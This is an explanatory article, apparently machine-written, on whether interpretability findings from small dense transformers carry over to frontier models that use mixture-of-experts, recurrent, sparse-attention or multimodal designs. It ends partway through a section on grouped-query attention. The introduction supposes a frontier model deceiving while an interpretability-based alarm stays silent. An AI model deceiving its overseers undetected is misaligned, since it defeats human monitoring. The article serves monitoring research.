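# Do mechanisms found in open dense transformers carry over to frontier models built differently?

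## What is inside a dense transformer, and what do newer designs change?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal quantities represent and which parts of the network use them to produce its outputs. Most of what the field knows about language models comes from transformers, particularly small, open, dense ones. In a dense transformer, every token (a word or piece of a word) passes through all the weights of every layer. Frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, often differ. They may send each token through only a fraction of their weights, replace or scale back the mechanism that connects tokens to one another, or take in images and sound as well as text.

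*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's goals. Suppose a safety team identifies the internal signal that accompanies deceptive answers in an open model and builds an alarm on it. The alarm is useful for a frontier model only if that model produces deceptive answers in much the same way. Otherwise the alarm may stay silent while the model deceives, and people monitoring it could not tell that the model was misbehaving.

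A finding transfers when it holds in a model other than the one it came from, and a method transfers when it still works there. A method can transfer even when the finding does not, since researchers may apply it successfully to a new model and find a different mechanism.

### One token through one layer

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", a dense transformer first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers it learned in training. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

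The attention layer comes first and consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the query at "is" with the key at each position up to and including "is", which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "France" carries information about France to the position where the model must produce an answer.

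The feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP) comes next, and it works on one position at a time with no access to the others. It expands the vector into a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, shrinks the result back down and adds it to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the division of labour roughly as follows: attention routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Leaving out a normalisation step, the whole layer is two additions:

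h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" gets the highest score. Because each component only adds to the stream, the final vector equals the starting vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward layers added. Researchers can therefore ask how much any one component contributed, which would be much harder in a network that overwrote its state at each step.

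The residual stream has no built-in axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information along the same coordinates, so the alarm in the example above could not simply be copied from one to the other. The method for building it can transfer, as can the knowledge that there is a signal to look for.

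### Features, superposition and circuits

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers mostly look for features rather than studying single neurons. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while running) that stands for a recognisable property of the input. Barez and colleagues define features more broadly, allowing curved shapes as well as straight directions. Under their definition, a feature's activity should predict the presence of the concept, and changing that activity should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

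Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, and the usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit many more that are nearly perpendicular. Features stored this way overlap slightly, which a model can tolerate if few of them are active at once.

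For example, superposition can fit three features into a two-dimensional plane by representing each as a unit arrow, with 120 degrees between arrows. If only one feature is active, the reading is 1 along its own arrow and −0.5 along each of the others, so discarding negative readings recovers it perfectly. If two are active together, each reads only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well only when features are rarely active together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models because, as Barez and colleagues note, neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

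Features describe what a model represents. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction head, which predicts "B" when given "A B … A". Elhage and colleagues worked it out in tiny transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace", and "Ada" appears again some lines later. In the first layer, one head attends from each token to the token just before it and copies information about that token forward, so the position of "Lovelace" carries the information "preceded by Ada". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the second "Ada" matches keys that carry this information. The head therefore attends to "Lovelace", and its output matrix raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token. The circuit needs both layers because the second head's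 match depends on information that the first head adds.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language could not help, and the heads still found the earlier copy. The example matters for other designs because it depends on a visible attention pattern, access to any earlier token, and tokens that recur exactly.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. High accuracy means that the activations contain this information, but not necessarily that the model uses it.

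A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training penalises both the error in rebuilding the activation and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty pushes most features to zero. People (or other language models) label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

A transcoder works like an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation, so its features describe what the layer does. Researchers can then replace the feed-forward layers with transcoders and trace how one feature affects another, usually while holding the attention patterns fixed. A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary of features across several layers or across two models. With two models, it separates the features they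 share from those specific to one model.

The other two tools are interventions. Ablation removes or zeroes a component, or part of the input, to see what depends on it. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", paste one activation from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that activation carried information about the country that the model later used.

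These tools are imprecise even on dense models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 small, an early dense model from OpenAI, in which replacing activations with SAE reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the SAE had trained on data for the task and by 40% when it had trained on general text. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. So a poor reconstruction on a new design is evidence against transfer only if the same tool does better on a comparable dense model. Similarly, a mismatch between the features SAEs find in two models means little if two SAEs trained on the same model disagree just as much.

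### Four departures from the dense design

Frontier models can combine several of the following changes. Each one leaves the residual stream in place and breaks a different assumption.

#### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits its feed-forward layers into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. This lets developers add weights without adding much computation per token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described layers with up to thousands of experts.

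*RouterInterp* (2026) gives the standard recipe. A router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, softmax turns the scores into probabilities gᵢ(x), and the layer keeps the top few. Its output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and the sum runs over the chosen experts only. Every other expert has a weight of zero and never runs.

MoE models break the assumption that every token passes through the same weights. In a dense model, a neuron in layer 10 processes every token, but in an MoE model it processes only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. Barez and colleagues give a range of 8 to 256 or more experts per layer. If a router picks 8 of 256 experts, the routing sparsity (the ratio of active experts to all experts) is 1/32, and there are about 410 trillion possible sets of experts in that one layer.

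The choice of experts is also abrupt, so a slight change in x can push one expert out of the top few and bring in another. This complicates activation patching, because a patch at one layer may change which experts run in later layers. Barez and colleagues point out that it is then hard to separate the effect of the patched information from that of the rerouting. A transcoder faces a related problem, since the function it has to imitate has jumps.

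Load balancing can also affect which experts the router chooses. Without it, training tends to collapse onto a few experts, so developers typically add a penalty that encourages even use. An expert may therefore receive a token partly to spread the load, and not only because of the token's content.

#### Recurrent layers

Ordinary attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, in a cache that grows with the text. A recurrent layer compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size state instead. One route to such a layer, which *PACE* (2026) sets out, is to take attention and remove the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of each value vᵢ times the match between its key kᵢ and the query, and simple algebra lets the query move outside:

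Σ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ q) = (Σ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The bracket on the right does not depend on the query, so the model can build it up one token at a time and discard the individual keys and values.

This plain version does much worse than transformers at language modelling, as *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) notes, and later designs add ways of forgetting. Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent layer, includes a decay factor γₜ. In the notation of *OSDN* (2026), its update and its output are

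Sₜ = γₜ Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

At each token, the layer shrinks the old state a little, adds the new value under the new key, and reads the result with the current query. With a constant decay of 0.99, a token's contribution falls below 1% of its original strength within 500 tokens. Other designs, such as Gated DeltaNet, also erase whatever the state already holds under the new key before adding the new value.

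*STEPQuant* (2026) gives the size of each head's state as the length of a key times the length of a value, however long the text is. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, that is 16,384 numbers per head.

Recurrent layers don't produce an attention pattern. In the induction circuit, a researcher could look at the head and see that it attended to "Lovelace". A recurrent layer mixes past tokens together in one matrix without computing a separate weight for each. For simple updates like Mamba-2's, one can calculate an implied weight for each earlier token by multiplying the accumulated decay by the match between key and query. But these weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they can't be read like an ordinary attention pattern.

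Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, treats directly readable attention weights as one ingredient of interpretability but warns that they do not reliably reveal the algorithm a model runs. Without these weights, researchers lose a good source of clues and have to rely more on causal tests. Those tests also become harder, because a patch at an early token now reaches later ones through every state in between. Barez and colleagues list tracing effects across state updates among the questions that earlier transformer studies never had to address. Hybrid models, which mix recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers, keep readable patterns in only some layers.

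#### Sparse attention

Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. Sparse attention reduces this computation by having each token attend to only a subset of the earlier tokens. Some versions fix the subset in advance, for instance to a window of recent tokens, and others select it based on content.

In a dense transformer, softmax gives every earlier token a weight above zero, and a tiny weight means that the head's query and key did not match. With sparse attention, a token may have a weight of exactly zero because the selection step dropped it before the head computed anything. If "Lovelace" is dropped, the induction head cannot copy it, however well the head itself works. The selection step then explains the failure, but an analysis that holds attention patterns fixed, as circuit tracing with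 transcoders usually does, does not explain why that step dropped the token.

#### Native multimodality

A native multimodal model trains from scratch on text and other media together. Such models commonly cut an image into small patches and sound into short segments, then turn each piece into a vector that enters the residual stream alongside the text tokens.

In models that also process images, text may not be enough to find and name the features. An SAE learns only from the activations it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues describe an example within text alone, in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining data generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted data had them. Similarly, a dictionary built from text may miss features that only pictures activate, or give a narrow, text-based label to a feature that responds to both text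 and pictures. Even the induction head needs a new definition for images, because a word such as "Ada" can recur exactly, while two patches of a photograph almost never have identical values.

### Very long prompts

Even if its architecture is unchanged, a model can also be used in conditions researchers haven't tested when people give it much longer text than the experiments used. Many interpretability results come from prompts of a sentence or a paragraph. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers measured the fidelity of transcoders that span many layers on short sequences, like those the transcoders were trained on.

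The change in scale is large. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives a head about 500,000 pairs of positions to score, and a prompt of a million tokens gives it about 500 billion. Softmax also makes all the earlier tokens compete for a total weight of one. Suppose the right key scores s points above all its rivals, and the rivals tie. Its share of the attention among n tokens is then

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

If the right token scores 10 points higher than all the others, and the others tie, it receives 96% of the weight among a thousand tokens and about 2% among a million. In real models the other tokens' scores differ, and a model trained on long texts may learn to give the right token a larger lead, so these figures don't predict how any particular head behaves. They do show that a head with the same weights and the same lead can copy a name almost perfectly from a short prompt but barely at all from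 a long one.

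## How far do open and proprietary models differ in design?

Developers of open models release the weights, so anyone can count the experts and see which layers use ordinary attention. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the company publishes. Google describes its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models as mixture-of-experts transformers that handle several media natively. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed much less. On the points Google discloses, Gemini is closer to the large open models of 2025 and 2026 than to the small dense models that most interpretability papers use.

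### What the companies disclose

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) describes the models as sparse MoE transformers with native support for text, vision and audio. "Sparse" refers to the experts and does not imply sparse attention. The team cut the number of tokens per video frame from 258 to 66, so a million tokens can hold about three hours of video instead of one hour. Most positions in such a prompt represent parts of video frames, a condition that text-only experiments do not test.

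Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) repeats the MoE description and adds that the model is not a modification of an earlier one. Google therefore chose a mixture-of-experts design again for a newly trained model. Its descriptions of both generations' architectures omit the number of parameters, the number of experts and the kind of attention. The last omission matters most for circuit analysis, because a transformer that reads a million tokens could use ordinary attention in every layer or in only a few.

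For later models, Google DeepMind's model cards mostly refer readers to earlier cards. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says the model is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) says that model is based on 3.6 Flash. The references continue through *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and end at the statement that Gemini 3 Pro is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model.

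"Based on" is a loose term. The Gemini Team trained the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and below by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's predictions. A distilled model can have a different number of layers or experts from its teacher. The later Flash models are probably MoE models too, but their layers may differ from those of Gemini 3 Pro.

The evidence for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design also does not extend to the next generation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report from October, deals largely with safeguards, misuse and loss of control. Gemini 4 is likely an MoE model because two earlier generations were, but the Gemini 3 model cards cannot confirm it.

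Anthropic's descriptions of Claude are harder to use. Anthropic introduces Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model", which could be a dense transformer, an MoE model or a hybrid. It does disclose that the two have the same weights and differ in their safeguards, so a mechanism found in the weights of one would also exist in the other.

A model's capabilities don't reveal its design either. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on long-context and multimodal tasks, among others. A model can do such tasks whether its layers are dense or mixture-of-experts, and whether its developer trained it on images from the start or added image input to a finished text model.

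OpenAI called GPT-4 a Transformer-style model in its 2023 technical report and declined to give further details of its architecture or size, citing competition and safety. In 2025 it described GPT-5 as a system with a router that sends requests to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. That router chooses between whole models, not between experts within one model. OpenAI did not state whether GPT-4 or the models in GPT-5 contain experts.

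### What a company's open models reveal about its closed ones

OpenAI and Google also release open models, which partly show what each company knows how to build. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are MoE transformers whose layers alternate between attending to all earlier tokens and attending only to the most recent 128. These models show that OpenAI can train this design and considered it worthwhile for at least one purpose.

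That purpose differs from a flagship's, however. OpenAI built the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. A model that OpenAI runs only in its own data centres does not have to meet that limit. The gpt-oss models also read only text, while OpenAI's main closed models accept images.

Google's open Gemma 4 models seem closer to its closed Gemini models. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Google Gemma 4?*, a vendor's blog post, traces them to the same research as Gemini 3, but that could mean shared data or training methods just as easily as a shared layer design. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes both dense and MoE models, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. Most use separate encoders to process images before passing them to the language model, while the 12-billion-parameter model takes in raw image patches and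 audio directly. Because designs vary this much within one open family, a single member is a poor guide to how a closed model is built.

The design of a company's proprietary models can't be reliably inferred from its open ones. In 2025, all the models in Google's main open Gemma 3 series were dense, but its proprietary Gemini 2.5 was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, as Google has disclosed.

Benchmark scores can't show whether a model is dense, because MoE and dense models can score similarly. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, compares the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B with the dense Gemma 4 31B. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the MoE model scores 82.6 and the dense model 85.2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they score 82.3 and 84.3.

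### The open models side by side

The table compares five models or families that interpretability researchers often use with eleven newer open models, and with Gemini 3 Pro as far as Google describes it. A shared expert processes every token, alongside the experts the router picks. Latent attention saves memory by storing a compressed version of each token's keys and values. By itself, it still lets a head read every earlier token. Ratios in the attention column give the number of layers of each kind.

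| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts used per layer | Attention | Context (tokens) | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Often studied** | | | | | | |
| GPT-2 small | 0.12B | all | none | ordinary | 1K | text |
| Pythia | 0.07B to 12B | all | none | ordinary | 2K | text |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.6B | all | none | window and ordinary, 1:1 | 8K | text |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8B | all | none | ordinary | 128K | text |
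| Qwen3 4B | 4B | all | none | ordinary | 32K | text |
| **Newer open models** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | latent | 128K | text |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671B | 37B | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | latent, sparse | 128K | text |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | compressed, partly sparse | 1M | text |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 8 of 128 | ordinary | 128K | text |
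| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 10 of 512, plus 1 shared | recurrent and ordinary, 3:1 | 256K | text, images, video |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 40B | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | latent, sparse | 200K | text |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 32B | 9B | 10 of 72, plus 1 shared | recurrent and ordinary, 9:1 | 128K | text |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 56B | all | none | recurrent and ordinary, 54:10 | 8K | text |
| Kimi Linear | 48B | 3B | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | recurrent and latent, 3:1 | 1M | text |
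| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 5.1B | 4 of 128 | window and ordinary, 1:1 | 128K | text |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 25.2B | 3.8B | 8 of 128, plus 1 shared | window and ordinary, 5:1 | 256K | text, images |
| **Closed** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not stated | not stated | MoE, numbers not stated | not stated | 1M | text, images, audio, video |

The use of experts mostly separates newer models, whether open or closed, from the ones researchers usually study. Ten of the eleven newer open models in the table have experts, as Gemini 3 Pro does, while none of the five often-studied entries do. However, most of the newer open models accept only text, so their inputs are more like GPT-2's than Gemini's. Qwen3.5 is closest to Gemini 3 Pro overall because it has experts, handles several media and has a context that its developers say users can extend to about a million tokens.

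The evidence on closed models in this comparison comes only from Google. If Claude or GPT turned out to be dense, the models researchers usually study would be more like them in that respect, though still far smaller.

The newer models also differ a great deal from one another. Granite activates about one routed expert in 7, Qwen3 one in 16 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro one in 64. A result from an MoE model at one end of that range may not hold at the other. In addition to the four departures described earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaces the single residual stream with several parallel streams that it mixes between layers. Tools that read one residual vector at each position need adapting to work on it.

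Some pairs of models help separate the effects of different design changes. DeepSeek made V3.2 by adding sparse attention to a model with the V3 design and training it further, without changing the expert layout. If a circuit exists in the earlier model but not in V3.2, the new attention is a plausible cause, although the extra training could also be responsible. Researchers can study recurrent layers in Nemotron-H, which has no experts, and experts in Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has no recurrent layers. Gemma 4 31B and 26B-A4B use the same 5:1 pattern of window and ordinary attention, as Raschka notes, so researchers can use them to compare dense and expert layers at roughly similar total size.

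### Why researchers keep using small dense models

The first obstacle to studying a model like DeepSeek-V3 is loading it. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes:

671 billion × 2 bytes = 1,342 GB

At 16 bits each, the weights of DeepSeek's model take up about 1,342 GB, which requires 17 GPUs with 80 GB each for the weights alone. GPUs usually come in servers of eight, so a researcher needs three servers. DeepSeek released the weights mostly at 8 bits, which halves the total to about 671 GB. That is still slightly more than the 640 GB in one such server, though a server with newer, larger-memory GPUs can hold it. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces the total to about 336 GB, which fits on five 80 GB GPUs.

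Compression can complicate interpretability research because rounding the weights changes the activations slightly, which can be enough to change which experts the router chooses. Researchers may then be studying a route through the model that the original would not have taken.

The full set of parameters has to stay accessible because the next token may need different experts, as Raschka points out for Gemma 4. The 37 billion active parameters alone would take 74 GB at 16 bits and fit on one GPU. Experts can be loaded from slower memory when a token needs them, but this makes experiments with thousands of runs very slow.

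DeepSeek-V3 needs about 258 times as much memory for its weights as Gemma 2 2B, which has 2.6 billion parameters, but only about 14 times as much computation per token, assuming computation is proportional to active parameters. An MoE model is cheap to run for a company that serves many users at once, because their requests share the stored experts, but it is much less convenient for a researcher who runs one prompt at a time.

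Training new SAEs also takes more storage and compute when the residual stream is wider. DeepSeek-V3's residual stream has 7,168 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Saving the stream after one layer for a billion tokens at 16 bits takes about 14 TB for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.5 TB for GPT-2 small. An SAE with 16 features per dimension would have about 1.6 billion parameters for each layer of DeepSeek-V3 and 19 million for each layer of GPT-2 small.

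Studying the experts one by one multiplies the work again. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 MoE layers with 256 routed experts each, so ablating every routed expert separately on a single prompt takes 14,848 runs, compared with 12 for the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small. Each expert also receives only one token in 32 if routing is perfectly even, so collecting a million examples for it requires 32 million tokens of text. Experts that the router rarely picks require more.

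These costs are high but not prohibitive. In 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same 671-billion-parameter design as DeepSeek-V3. Most academic groups would struggle to afford this, especially if they repeated the training from different random starting points to see which features were stable.

Researchers studying small dense models can also use tools built up over years. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, includes more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, and the Llama Scope project provides SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can download these and start with the features. TransformerLens, a widely used library, long relied on its own version of each supported model so that the same code could read or replace a given activation in any of them. A new kind of layer needs new code, and fast implementations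 of MoE layers often combine several steps, which hides the intermediate values researchers want to see.

Another reason to keep studying GPT-2 small is that researchers have already worked out several of its circuits, so they can check whether a new method recovers them. DeepSeek-V3 has far fewer established results to check against.

Memory limits explain why researchers avoid the largest models, but not why they prefer dense ones. At 16 bits, the weights of the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B take about 50 GB and fit on a single 80 GB GPU. Granite 4.0-H-Tiny, which combines experts with recurrent layers, has 7 billion parameters and needs about 14 GB, slightly less than the dense Llama 3.1 8B.

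## When do two models have the same mechanism?

Suppose a researcher finds an induction head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The finding transfers if another model also has an induction head. A more general claim would be that transformers usually continue repeated text with induction heads. The search method transfers if it also works on the other model.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied one method to the dense models Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and the MoE model OLMoE, which all use about a billion parameters per token, and only the method transferred. It selects heads by their attention pattern, ablates them as a group, and compares the damage with the damage from ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. One of the four tasks was indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went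 to the park, John gave a ball to" with "Mary".

Ablating the heads that attend to the previous token cut accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo. OLMo depended most on heads that attend to the repeated name ("John") and suppress it, while OLMoE depended most on heads that attend to the correct name. The finding from Pythia did not hold in either of the other models. Pythia and OLMo are both dense, so a finding can fail to transfer even between models without experts or recurrent layers.

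### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They presented this claim, the universality hypothesis, as speculative. They found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns, in four image networks of different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal and did not know whether such simple visual features were typical or exceptional.

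They also said that better evidence would involve establishing what several features respond to in each model, then showing that similar weights connect those features. Correlation alone is not enough because two highly correlated neurons can detect different things. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies.

If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile a catalogue of features and look for them in each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for an intermediate case in which only some lessons transfer.

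Five years later, Sharkey and colleagues still called the generality of findings "a somewhat open question". Most research had covered only convolutional image networks and text models based on BERT or GPT, so it is hard to tell which observations apply to neural networks in general. The review reports more on the transfer of methods, some of which researchers have successfully moved from transformers to recurrent models.

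### Five ways for circuits to correspond

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five axes along which circuits in two models might correspond. The table applies each to the induction head.

| Axis | What the two models share | For induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that do the same job | Each model has a head that copies the token after an earlier match |
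| Developmental | The time in training when the components appear | The heads form after a similar number of training tokens |
| Positional | The components' depth in the network | The heads sit at a similar fraction of the way through the layers |
| Relational | Connections to other components | Each head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer |
| Configurational | Geometry of the weights or activations | The heads' weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

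Trott treats the functional axis as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and the others as further evidence. For induction heads, he cites support for the first four axes. In a later essay, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, he writes that he knows of no study of the fifth. The list omits a head's number within its layer because that number is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job in two models.

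He tested two of the axes on previous-token heads, which supply the first step of the induction circuit. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size trained from different random seeds. At 16 points in training, he ran English stories through each model and measured how much attention each head gave to the preceding token. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

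R = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention from token i to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token attention tended to emerge around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. Its growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between same-size models trained from different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more strongly.

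The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, they showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

The correlations probably make the agreement look stronger than it is, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will correlate highly. All the models also learned from the same data, so the shared timing may not hold for models trained on different data. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not ablate them to test whether the models' predictions depend on them.

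His results are still a useful baseline for comparing architectures. If changing only the random seed can move a head by a layer, finding it one layer later in a hybrid model is not evidence that the recurrent layers moved it.

### What remains without attention heads?

Some of these axes don't apply as stated to a purely recurrent model. The configurational axis is the hardest to apply, at least for weights, because many recurrent layers have no exact counterparts to an induction head's query and key matrices. The relational axis needs rewording because a purely recurrent model has no previous-token head or induction head. A researcher could instead ask whether one component records which token came before and a later component uses that record to copy.

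The positional axis still applies to layers, but not to heads. In a hybrid model, a mechanism's position partly reflects the design, because attention heads can form only in the layers where the developer put attention. The developmental axis also still applies if researchers have training checkpoints and a way to recognise the mechanism in them. Trott's own score would not work, because it requires an attention pattern.

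That leaves function, which is easy to define too loosely. If "the same function" means only that both models continue repeated text correctly, every competent model qualifies and we learn nothing about mechanisms. With closed models, outsiders can often compare only behaviour. With open weights, researchers can apply a stricter test, such as whether each model has a small set of components whose removal stops the copying but leaves other abilities intact. They can also compare features instead of components, as *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) does.

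Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a test that does not require matching heads. They take a model whose circuit for a task is known and alter parts outside that circuit, producing variants that should still solve the task the same way. They then check whether the original's internal representations are closer to a variant's or to a second model's. The original and the second model score 0 if the variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

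On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two families. Like Xu's results, this shows a large difference between dense transformers. The test might extend to other architectures, but researchers would first have to find the circuit in each model to know which parts they can safely alter.

The answer also depends on how detailed the comparison is. Sun and Toneva built six small transformers by hand to check whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting models and 0.01 between the sorting and counting models. The four sorting mechanisms could be called the same if the goal is only to know whether a model sorts, but not if the goal is to edit a particular step.

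### Why comparing released models is not enough

Suppose a circuit exists in the dense Llama 3.1 8B but not in Granite 4.0-H-Small, which has experts and recurrent layers. Those layers might explain the difference, but Granite also has four times as many parameters, and its developer used different training data and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

Each of these differences can affect a circuit. If one tokenizer keeps "Lovelace" whole and another splits it in two, the second model has to copy two tokens in the right order. Xu avoided this problem by using only prompts in which every word was a single token for all three models. Larger models' circuits also need more components even when the overall algorithm stays the same, according to work cited by Sun and Toneva.

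Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, is another possible cause of differences between models. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits the model already has, and other evidence that it can hide abilities without removing them. A researcher who compares a raw model with an assistant may therefore mistake an effect of post-training for one of architecture.

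### Better-controlled comparisons

One solution is to train two architectures on the same data. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, with its hybrid counterpart, Olmo Hybrid 7B. The two are closely matched in data, tokenizer and training recipe. On average, the hybrid gave the correct next token about 4% more probability when it was a content word, such as a noun, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "the". Its advantage almost disappeared on repeated phrases, where a model can copy from earlier in the text.

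This pattern fits the idea that attention is good at copying, but Li and Merrill compared the models' predictions, not their circuits. A circuit study of the same pair would be more informative than one of Llama and Granite. With only one training run of each design, though, it would also need models trained from other seeds to rule out chance differences like those in Trott's experiment.

Another approach is to convert a trained model to a new architecture. Llamba-8B, for example, is a recurrent model distilled from the transformer Llama 3.1 8B, and *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes how to distill Pythia transformers into recurrent Mamba models. Since the new model learns from the old one, the two have more in common than separately trained models do. If a circuit is still present after conversion, the new architecture can support it, though a model with that architecture might not learn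 it when trained from scratch.

If a circuit disappears, the new architecture may not be the cause. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, an ordinary transformer with half as many layers, trained to imitate it. The IOI circuit collapsed in the smaller model, and the main contribution in another circuit moved from layer 9 to layer 4, even though DistilGPT-2 still uses attention. A conversion study therefore needs a control in which the student has the same architecture as its teacher.

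Researchers can also replace a single part of a model. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, identified heads in recurrent models that retrieve information from earlier text. Replacing just one of these heads with an attention-based version improved retrieval, and raised scores on a multiple-choice test more than adding attention elsewhere did. The comparison is between positions in the same model, so differences in training data cannot explain the result. The experiment gives good evidence about what that head does, but not about what a model with attention there from the start would have learned.

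### Does grouped-query attention concentrate circuits?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes a causal claim about a smaller design change, grouped-query attention. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention saves memory by letting several query heads share one key-value head. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so seven query heads share each key-value head.

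Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many ablations it took to do 80% of the possible damage on each task. The last row uses facts that all three models in a family get right.

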